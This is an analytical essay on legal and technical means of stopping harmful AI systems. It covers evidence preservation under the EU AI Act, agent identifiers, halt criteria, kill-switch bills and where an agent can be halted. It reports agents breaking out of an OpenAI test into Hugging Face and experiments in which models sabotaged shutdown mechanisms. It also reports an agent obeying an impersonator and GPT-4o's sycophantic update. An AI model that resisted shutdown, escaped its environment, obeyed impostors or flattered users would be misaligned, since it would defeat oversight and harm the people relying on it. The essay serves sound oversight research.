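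Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes and the related code to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than the original search because somebody had already chosen the right changes to examine. Still, the result suggests that AI tools may shorten interpretation more than any legal duty will.

### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

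In September 2025 Anthropic also reversed the compiler-related change for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. A provider of a high-risk system that did the same after a serious incident would have to consider Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act. *Article 73* requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

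The Commission's draft guidance interprets alteration broadly. Factors to consider include software updates, hardware replacements, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Undoing a recent change would normally be a configuration change or a software update, so the paragraph's two aims conflict. A quick repair ends the harm but may also remove the only working example of the fault.

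The conflict causes little delay if the provider acts sensibly. The Act requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their approval, and Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, so an engineer could send a short notice and begin the repair a minute later. But if a cautious legal department spends a day on the wording, or waits a day for a reply that the law does not require, the fault continues for another day.

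A provider may still stop the system. The restriction applies to investigations that alter a system, and switching a system off is not an investigation. It normally leaves the model, configuration and logs unchanged. The same paragraph also requires corrective action, and forcing a provider to keep a dangerous system running as evidence would defeat the Act's purpose. However, the draft guidance doesn't mention stopping a system, so compliance officers have no written assurance that it is allowed. The final version could give that assurance in one sentence.

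Some ways of stopping an AI system destroy evidence. An agent's working state, including the text it is processing and its temporary files, may disappear when the program ends. If the harm allows a short delay, engineers can cut the agent's network access, freeze it, copy its state and then shut it down. If the agent is deleting patient records, they should stop it at once, even if that destroys evidence. Existing law offers little guidance on such choices. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what a firm must preserve when it interrupts a system.

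Article 73(6) also has a timing problem. It begins "Following the reporting of a serious incident", so a provider that repairs the system on day two and reports on day ten could argue that the restriction had not yet begun. An authority would reply that this reading makes the rule pointless. A better duty would require providers to save a copy of the affected version, its configuration and its logs as soon as they become aware of an incident. They could then repair the original immediately. Saving a copy takes little extra work for a system that changes only with updates, because the provider usually stores each version anyway. Systems that keep learning from use would need frequent copies.

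### Identifying agents from outside

Logs don't help an outsider who doesn't know whose logs to ask for. The moderator of the German wiki had this problem, and so did Hugging Face, which stopped the July intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. People who encounter the instance could use it to look up related information, such as whom to contact to shut it down. Aircraft registrations similarly lead from a particular plane to its owner and type. In practice, the firm running the agent could attach a digital signature to each web request, and the receiving site could check the signature against a key the firm had published. A wiki moderator would find the identifier in the server's records and write to the firm the same day.

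Another 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, combines identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring. A common identifier would let investigators join records that different organisations hold, such as a wiki's record of an edit and the developer's record of the instruction that led to it. Without one, somebody has to match the records by time and network address. The AI Act does not require such an identifier. Its public database registers high-risk systems as products but does not identify running copies.

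Privacy is the most serious objection. If a person's agent used the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, the three could combine what they knew about its owner. To prevent this, the identifier could change with each task and point only to the firm that runs the agent, and only that firm could link it to a customer. Investigators would then have to ask the firm for the link, which would bring back some of the delay. That seems acceptable, because the firm can stop its own agent without telling anyone who the customer is. Pooling everyone's activity logs would save more time, but a single leak would expose what many people had asked their agents to do.

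Storing logs costs less than protecting and searching them. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and each produces five megabytes of text, six months of logs come to about 915 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical cloud price, storing them costs around $18,000 a month. A small firm would probably have to buy protection and search from its provider.

Identifiers also depend on cooperation. Someone running a downloaded open-weight model on a private computer can leave the identifier out, and a website can't always tell an unidentified agent from a person. Sites could require identification only for risky actions such as payments, which is close to where Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified. An agent that escapes a test environment might also drop its identifier, unless the firm attaches the identifier where traffic leaves its network. Identifiers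 would therefore help most with accidents at firms that want to be reachable, and would do little against deliberate misuse.

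## Decision: halt criteria set in advance

A system can keep running even when good records show what it is doing. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how responders linked the scan to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using an internal software store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. Detection and much of the diagnosis were complete on the first day, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down, and on 5 July the company took it offline. The company is now writing down which behaviours require escalation and who may pause or terminate the activity, which suggests that the people on call in June had no clear rule to apply.

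### What a criterion settles beforehand

A halt criterion specifies what evidence is enough to stop the system, who may act on it and what that person does. The lender could write, "If the system rejects 80 or more of the last 200 applicants, the duty manager switches every branch to manual assessment." Nobody then has to find a senior manager, explain the figures and argue about whether they are bad enough.

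In the invented case, stopping before diagnosis cuts the total time from 100 hours to 76. A halt criterion based on the rejection rate makes such an early stop routine and removes nearly all of the 4 hours spent deciding, leaving about 72.

People also decide more slowly when a live system is at stake. Stopping it causes certain and immediate losses, usually for the department of whoever gives the order, while the harm from carrying on is uncertain and often falls on strangers. Setting a halt criterion in advance lets people debate when to stop before an incident occurs. It also protects the duty manager, who can point to the rule if the alarm turns out to be false.

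A halt criterion should name the person responsible for stopping the system, and a deputy for the hours when that person is asleep, because people who merely have permission to stop it may not act. Perez recounts the case of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Any rider could have pressed the marked stop button, but it was nobody's job in particular, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes until a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later.

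The halt criteria should also state when the system may start again, because people hesitate to stop a system if they don't know how they will get it running again. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

### When to stop before knowing the cause

Suppose that an alarm has gone off and that staff need d hours to find out whether it is real. If they leave the system running, the expected harm in the meantime is p × h × d, where p is the chance that the alarm is real and h is the harm per hour. If they stop the system and the alarm was false, they have paid C, the cost of a needless stop. They should stop at once if

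p × h × d > C

Suppose the lender's alarm has a 30% chance of being real, a real fault does €400 of harm an hour, and confirming it takes 24 hours. The expected harm of waiting is 0.3 × 400 × 24 = €2,880. Assessing loans by hand for that day costs €2,000, so the lender should stop the system. If the chance were 20%, the expected harm would be €1,920, and the lender should keep the system running while it checks. The two options are equal when the chance is a little under 21%.

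The table applies the rule to other cases. All the amounts are invented.

| Case | p | h | d | p × h × d | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, alarm from a single monitor | 1% | €400 | 24 hours | €96 | €2,000 | Keep running |
| Lender, alarm confirmed by a second automatic check | 50% | €400 | 24 hours | €4,800 | €2,000 | Stop |
| One agent task that staff can easily rerun | 1% | €10,000 | 30 minutes | €50 | €20 | Stop |
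| Hospital tool that ranks emergency patients | 20% | €30,000 | 2 hours | €12,000 | €50,000 | Keep running |

The first two rows differ only in the quality of the alarm, so a firm that improves its monitors can justify stopping sooner. The agent task is worth stopping even on an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100, because a needless stop costs almost nothing. In the hospital, switching the tool off would leave nurses to rank a full waiting room from scratch, so a partial response is more sensible. If having a nurse check every ranking cost €3,000 and prevented 80% of the harm, it would save €9,600 in expectation and be worth ordering at once.

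C usually grows with the length of the stop. If the lender's €2,000 consists of €800 for calling in staff and restarting, plus €50 an hour, then a 12-hour check costs €1,400. The expected harm over 12 hours is €1,440, so the lender should still stop, whereas it would have waited if C were fixed at €2,000. Strictly, C should also be multiplied by 1 − p, since a stop is needless only when the alarm is false. This hardly affects weak alarms, but for an alarm that is right nine times in ten, it cuts the expected harm needed to justify a stop to a tenth.

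The decision can't be left entirely to the firm, because the firm may not count harm to others when it applies the rule. If rejected applicants bear €300 of the €400 hourly harm and the lender counts only its own €100, it puts the expected harm of waiting at only €720 and keeps the system on. A legal duty to suspend makes the firm act as if it also bore the other €300.

### Criteria for models and systems already in use

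Few existing criteria were written for a running system that has started to go wrong. The text of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), comes fairly close. Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter commits providers to define measurable risk tiers for their most capable models, based mainly on what a model can do, to explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and to leave a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. If they have not, or foresee that they soon will not, they must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

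Measure 4.2 covers use and recall, so it reaches models already on the market. But the trigger is the provider's own assessment of the model's risk, and the measure sets no deadline for a new assessment after a warning sign. The chapter also applies to models, not AI systems. If one company's customer-service agent started deleting accounts because of a badly written instruction, the underlying model would be as acceptable as before.

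Anthropic's first policy had a clear halt criterion. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now publishes recommendations for the whole industry and a separate list of its own plans. It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

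One of its more concrete thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if the company observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Double the rate means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would become an 81-fold one. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to documentation dated a day earlier, the company's newest model did not itself meet the threshold. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published risk reports with outside review. These measures are useful, but none of them involves stopping a system.

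Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models. A firm can evidently pause without having committed to do so. But outsiders could not have predicted the date of the pause from the company's policy, and they can't tell from the policy when the pause should end.

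The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a written case for its safety before releasing it and, for levels that concern AI research, before large-scale internal use. Because these reviews happen before launch, a decision to halt a model over a fault that appears in its third month of use needs a different trigger.

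The second part of Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to suspend a system already in use if they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. Because a reason to suspect danger is enough, the deployer does not have to finish diagnosis first.

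The weakness is the Act's definition of risk, which comes from product-safety law and covers only possible harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Suppose the lender's system starts to reject 40% of applicants instead of 30%. If the extra rejections fall mostly on one ethnic group, the lender has reason to suspect a breach of fundamental rights and must suspend the system. If they fall at random, it could argue that the system has merely become less accurate at assessing credit. The lender won't know which is true until somebody breaks down the figures by ethnicity. The article requires it to inform others "without undue delay" but sets no time limit for this analysis or for suspending the system.

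A provider could close much of this gap in the instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. Instructions that told lenders to suspend the system at 80 rejections in 200 would make a vague duty precise. However, a provider has commercial reasons not to list the ways its product might fail.

### The restriction of work on Astra

The clearest test of a company threshold came in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities at two levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems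 without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

OpenAI concluded on 6 August, after a few days of tests, that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because, under it, doubt is a reason to act. If the standard had required proof, OpenAI would have had to wait for the proof it published on 1 September, nearly four weeks later.

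OpenAI paused less than its framework had promised. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. On Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not yet meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August.

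A partial pause can be justified, because work that already ran in isolated, monitored environments was less dangerous, and stopping it would also have delayed safety tests. OpenAI had set a threshold for when it would act, but had not decided in advance how far it would go. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

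The threshold also measures what a model can do, but most faults are things a system has done. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical, took part in the Hugging Face break-in in July. The break-in crossed no capability threshold that would have stopped the model.

### Three criteria with a clock

Some halt criteria are precise enough that an inspector could later check whether a firm met them. They come from a chatbot bill, a car regulation and the rules OpenAI has set for itself since the break-in.

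California's Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act would apply to companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes what it would require. If the operator's monitoring detects a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, the chatbot must warn the user and offer a crisis line number. If the monitoring detects a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot must immediately stop conversing until a human moderator has reviewed the case. The moderator must document the reasons for whatever happens next, but the outcome depends on the operator's own policy.

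The two-step trigger reduces needless pauses. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a user who is in no danger about once in 200 days. If the errors are independent, a second one follows within 72 hours about 1.5% of the time, so a needless pause happens roughly once in 13,000 days. In practice the errors would cluster, because someone who writes crime fiction with a chatbot will be flagged repeatedly. The second step also reduces sensitivity. A monitor that recognises 90% of real statements will recognise two in a row only 81% of the time.

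GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that an earlier draft fixed the pause at 20 minutes. The amended bill replaced this with a review by a person, but set no time limit. Someone whose chatbot pauses at three in the morning could wait until the office opens, with the crisis line as the alternative. The bill would at least have made operators record how long each pause lasts. It passed the Assembly but never became law. Its author, Gail Pellerin, had the Senate committee's final hearing cancelled on 26 June 2026.

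Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), when a car's automated lane keeping system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over and immediately switches off any on-board display the driver was using for something else. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a standstill. After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

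Global Auto Regs' *UN R157* (2022) records that amendments raised the top speed for automated lane keeping systems to 130 km/h. A car at that speed covers about 360 metres during the ten-second decision limit. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the stopping manoeuvre allows, then takes about nine seconds and another 160 metres. Actuation is a large part of the total, but the decision has a fixed limit that applies even if the driver is asleep.

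OpenAI set its own time limits after the break-in. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. When both targets are met, the pause comes within about an hour of the first signal, whereas after the June alert no stop came for eight days.

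| Criterion | What starts it | Time allowed for the decision | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSE Act (never enacted) | Second crisis statement within 72 hours | None; the chatbot stops immediately | The chatbot stays silent |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car's request that the driver take over | 10 seconds | The car slows to a standstill |
| OpenAI's internal rule | Page about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | 30 minutes | The activity continues, until OpenAI finishes its automatic shutdown |

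The last column matters most. At OpenAI, doubt leads to a pause, but somebody still has to order it, so a test continues if nobody responds. The company is working on tools that would end a test if the people it pages don't answer. In products built on Astra, its monitors already stop some suspicious activity without waiting for a person.

### Where thresholds fail

A firm that does its own testing can avoid crossing its own threshold by running easier tests, testing less often, or setting its monitor to trigger rarely. Under the PAUSE Act, a chatbot operator could almost never pause if it trained its detector to classify every statement as fiction. Another problem is that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, as Anthropic's policy warns.

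Halt criteria tied to events are harder to game than those tied to capabilities. Whether an agent reached the open internet is a matter of fact, and outsiders sometimes notice it first. Planted faults can test both a monitor and the response to its alarms. Neither outside observation nor planted faults help much with capability tests, for which outside evaluators with real access are probably the best available check.

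Firms also revise their thresholds, often as their models approach them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework now that its models were reaching the thresholds in it. Some revisions reflect what a company has learned. A threshold written in 2023 was based on guesses about models that did not exist yet, and holding a company to a bad guess would not make anyone safer. But a revision is suspect when it comes as a model approaches the threshold. A rule could delay changes by, say, 90 days, and keep a model that has already crossed the old threshold subject to it until an outside reviewer agrees to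 the change.

Others argue that thresholds are too high to matter. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical level for cybersecurity "extremely high" and the High level vague. Astra reached the Critical level about sixteen months after OpenAI published the rewritten framework, so that level was attainable. But the July break-in supports the criticism, because GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to serious harm while below that level. Several lower thresholds with milder responses would deal with this better than a single high threshold with a drastic response. A first alarm might cut an agent's network access, and a second might end the task.

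Users will object to needless stops. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. It also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. In the earlier example of a million runs, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of sound runs would stop 9,999 of them, costing about €200,000 at €20 each. It would also stop 99 faulty runs. If each would otherwise have done €10,000 of harm an hour for half an hour, the stops prevent €495,000 of harm. With 3% wrong flags, the cost rises to about €600,000, which is more than the harm prevented. The calculation leaves out the harm done if people who are interrupted too often move to a product with no monitor.

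Firms cannot write specific criteria for faults that nobody foresaw. Before this year, few would have thought to write one about agents leaving each other notes in the folder names of a software store. OpenAI's rule partly solves this because, whatever the fault is, the rule depends only on whether people can explain an alarm as harmless within 30 minutes. It does not cover faults that set off no alarm, which are a problem for the detection stage.

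A written threshold can do harm if staff treat it as the only reason to stop. Someone who would have switched a system off on instinct may leave it on because it is still just below the limit. The criterion should therefore require staff to stop the system once it is met, but leave them the power to stop it earlier.

### What the law should fix

Legislators could write the threshold into law, or could require only that each firm set one and keep to it. The car regulation takes the first approach, as do stock exchange rules that halt trading after prices fall by a fixed amount. A threshold fixed in law works when the systems are similar, the signal is easy to measure, and everyone agrees on what counts as a safe stop. Ten seconds is a reasonable wait in any car, but no single rejection rate would suit every lender, because the share of risky borrowers varies widely between lenders.

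California's SB 53 takes the second approach by requiring large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a developer for ignoring its own rule, but the developer decides how strict that rule is and can relax it beforehand. This also gives firms a reason to commit to less. Anthropic now describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public goals, not hard commitments, though it handles SB 53 compliance in separate documents.

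As a middle course, the law could set the time limit and the default action, and let the firm choose the alarms because it knows its own system. For high-risk systems and for agents that can act outside their operator's network, a statute could require a written halt criterion before use begins. Under this criterion, the system would stop or switch to a restricted mode if a serious alarm went off and nobody could show within the time limit that it was false. The limit could be an hour for agents and a day for a credit-scoring system. The firm would file its chosen alarms with the authority. This would also give Article 26(5) the time limit it lacks.

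The default would have to allow for cases like the hospital's, where stopping is the more dangerous choice. A firm could apply in advance for a different default, such as having a nurse check every ranking, and would have to submit the calculations that justify it. Authorities would need staff who can check those calculations, and many don't have such staff yet.

The law should also protect the person who stops a system in good faith. A vendor's contract may promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and a duty manager who knows this will hesitate. If the halt criterion were set by statute, the firm could cite it when a customer complains about a false alarm. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers hold back a suspect model,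 by choice or because the law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI both showed in 2026 that they were sometimes willing to do so. A legal requirement would matter most for firms that are unwilling, and for night-shift staff at any firm.

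## Actuation: duties to build and test a means of stopping

After the duty manager orders a stop, the system keeps running until a person or an automatic control has halted every copy of it. In the invented case this took the lender two hours. It can take much longer for an agent whose parts run on several firms' computers, and it may be impossible if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Most laws on actuation require firms to have a means of stopping, but few limit how long the stop may take.

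### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under paragraph 4(e), the provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

So the provider supplies the means of stopping and the deployer's staff use it, while no public authority has the power to use it. Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A vendor could give the lender a switch on the screen, or a page of instructions for disconnecting the system from the loan software. Perez adds that the provider must assess these measures in the technical documentation before sale and describe them in the instructions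 for use.

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system. A procedure that takes two days to reach every branch fits the wording of paragraph 4(e) as well as one that takes a second. An authority could reasonably argue that a two-day stop doesn't let people oversee the system "effectively", as the article also requires. But the authority would have no figure to rely on, and the provider could answer that the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't define "safe state" either.

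The duty can also fall on a firm that doesn't control the system. Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. Suppose a recruitment company rebrands a CV-screening system that still runs on the original developer's servers. The recruitment company must give its customers a stop procedure, but only the developer can shut down the servers. The developer must give the new provider reasonable technical access, though that duty is meant to help the provider show compliance. The two firms would therefore have to agree by contract which of them stops each part of the system.

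### Two American proposals

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers of the largest models, before they began training, to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". Perez explains that a full shutdown covered the training run, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

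The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require a firm to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The duty would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at firms that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. When writing the detailed rule, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider graduated steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The bill would also let the Secretary order a stop.

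| Rule | Who must have the means | What must stop | Speed required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider of a high-risk system | The system, in a safe state | None stated | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models; some operators of computing clusters | Training, the model and the derivatives the developer controls | "Promptly" | Vetoed in 2024 |
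| H.R. 9917 | The largest commercial providers | Output, access, single accounts or the whole system | None for the capability | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |

The separate capabilities in H.R. 9917 would help, because a firm that can only switch everything off will hesitate longer than one that can suspend a single account. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) argues that developers of powerful models currently have no duty to keep a working ability to intervene. That is a fair description of US federal law.

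However, the bill weakens this duty by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the firm corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Because the bill doesn't require firms to test their stop controls, a firm could first discover a defect when it tried to use the control in an emergency, and still avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days. This grace period makes sense for paperwork errors, but not for a failed stop control.

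### Where an agent can be halted

An agent consists of a model, which only writes text, and an ordinary program that acts on that text. To send an email, the model writes a request, and the program, which holds the account's password, sends the message. Perez points out that people can stop the program by conventional means, such as cancelling a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

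Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent starts paying forged invoices. The agent's program runs on a server rented from a cloud company, and the model runs in its developer's data centre. The table applies Perez's six halting points to this case.

| Halting point | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer | The model writes no new requests | Payments it has already requested |
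| Connections to tools | The wholesaler | The agent loses its access to the bank | The agent may try another route, such as emailing the accounts department |
| The server running the program | The wholesaler or the cloud company | This copy of the agent stops | Somebody, or automatic software, may start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | The model answers no requests on those servers | The program, with payments already under way |
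| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator, if the chips had such a control | All computing on those chips stops | Work on other chips |
| The power supply | The data centre or the utility | Everything in the building stops | Copies in other buildings; the cut may also damage the logs |

Stopping the agent at any of these points does not recover money already sent. The order of the steps and the number of people doing them also matter. If cancelling the agent's bank access takes 2 minutes, withdrawing the queued payments takes 30 and shutting down the server takes 10, one person needs 42 minutes to do all three, and three people working at once need 30. If the wholesaler instead starts by asking the developer to suspend its account and waits five hours for a reply, the queued payments go out during the wait.

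Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that requires halting a system at several points at once. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to sign written agreements with their component suppliers, but those agreements concern information and technical access for compliance. A small amendment could extend them to stopping the system, by requiring each supplier to state which part it can halt, how fast, and whom to call outside working hours.

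Researchers have also proposed processors that stop unless somebody keeps renewing their licence, which reverses the usual default. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down every lawful user's chips, by mistake or under pressure.

An agent may also resist being stopped. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These were artificial tests, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among 1,213 real incidents. Still, an instruction to the agent is a poor stop control, and the control should work at a point that the agent can't change.

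Other agents stop for the wrong person. In one known case, a stranger copied the display name of an agent's owner, and the agent followed the stranger's orders to erase its files, shut down and give the stranger administrative control. A stop control therefore needs to check who is using it, but passwords slow people down in an emergency. A sensible compromise would let many people pause an agent but only a few delete its files or change who controls it, so that an unwarranted pause would require only a restart.

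### Copies that the developer cannot reach

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. SB 1047 therefore limited the required shutdown to derivatives under the developer's control. H.R. 9917 covers firms that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, so a firm that only publishes weights probably falls outside it.

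Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on downloaded weights is that system's provider and must give its customers a procedure for stopping it. This works for a fault in one hospital but badly for a fault in the model itself, because every provider and deployer must then hear about it and act. Suppose 100 hospitals run systems built on the same model, and each has an independent 95% chance of stopping its own within a day of the warning. On average, five systems would still be running after that day, and the chance that all 100 had stopped would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

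Authorities have tried to reach copies in other ways. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a photo company, Everalbum, to delete the models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, since outsiders can't easily verify that no copy is left. Authorities can also restrict how people find material. In 2014 the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, while the original pages stayed online. A law could similarly require the platforms that distribute models to take down a faulty one. That would prevent new downloads but leave existing copies running. Perez found no instrument aimed at those platforms.

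Openly released weights also protect users from a stop that someone else imposes. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and general access to the public one did not return until 1 July. A hospital running a downloaded model would not have been affected. But because downloaded copies can't be recalled under any later duty, an open model should be examined for dangerous faults before release.

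### Timing a withdrawal: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published enough detail about its withdrawal of one model update to show how long it took. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and every user had it by Friday. The update made the model flatter users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

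| Stage | What happened | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and diagnosis | OpenAI watched early use and feedback until the problem was clear on Sunday 27 April | Two days after the release was complete |
| Decision | OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday | Up to a day |
| Actuation | The previous version replaced the update | About 24 hours |

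Actuation took OpenAI about a quarter of the four days between the complete release of its ChatGPT update and the end of the withdrawal, compared with 2% in the lender's case. An instant switch would therefore have saved OpenAI's users about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back overnight, while paying users waited until later on Tuesday.

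OpenAI says it took the day to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a hasty switch that failed could have left all of them without it. The change to the system prompt was a cheap intermediate step that reached users sooner. Suppose it removed half of the harm, and users then moved back to the old version at a steady rate over the 24 hours. The withdrawal would have caused as much harm as six hours of the unmodified update, since

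0.5 × 0.5 × 24 = 6

The company could do this because it had an earlier version that still worked. A duty to keep the last sound version ready to run would shorten actuation for any system that changes through updates. It would help less when every stored version has the same fault.

### How often anything stops a harmful system

One withdrawal by a rich company can't show how AI systems are usually stopped. Perez studied a much larger set of cases using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules publicly registered in advance. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

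In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing interrupted the harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a private firm, such as withdrawing its own product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
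| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

The study also examined why the other 972 went on. In 340 of them, somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something it needed was missing, which Perez classed as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among the 35 of these 632 cases that involved agents, however, technology was missing in 30.

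This suggests that a duty to build a stop control would matter most for agents, but the evidence is limited because only 6 of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. The missing technology was not always a switch either. One of Perez's examples of a technical gap is a failure of detection, in which a Tesla with brakes drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

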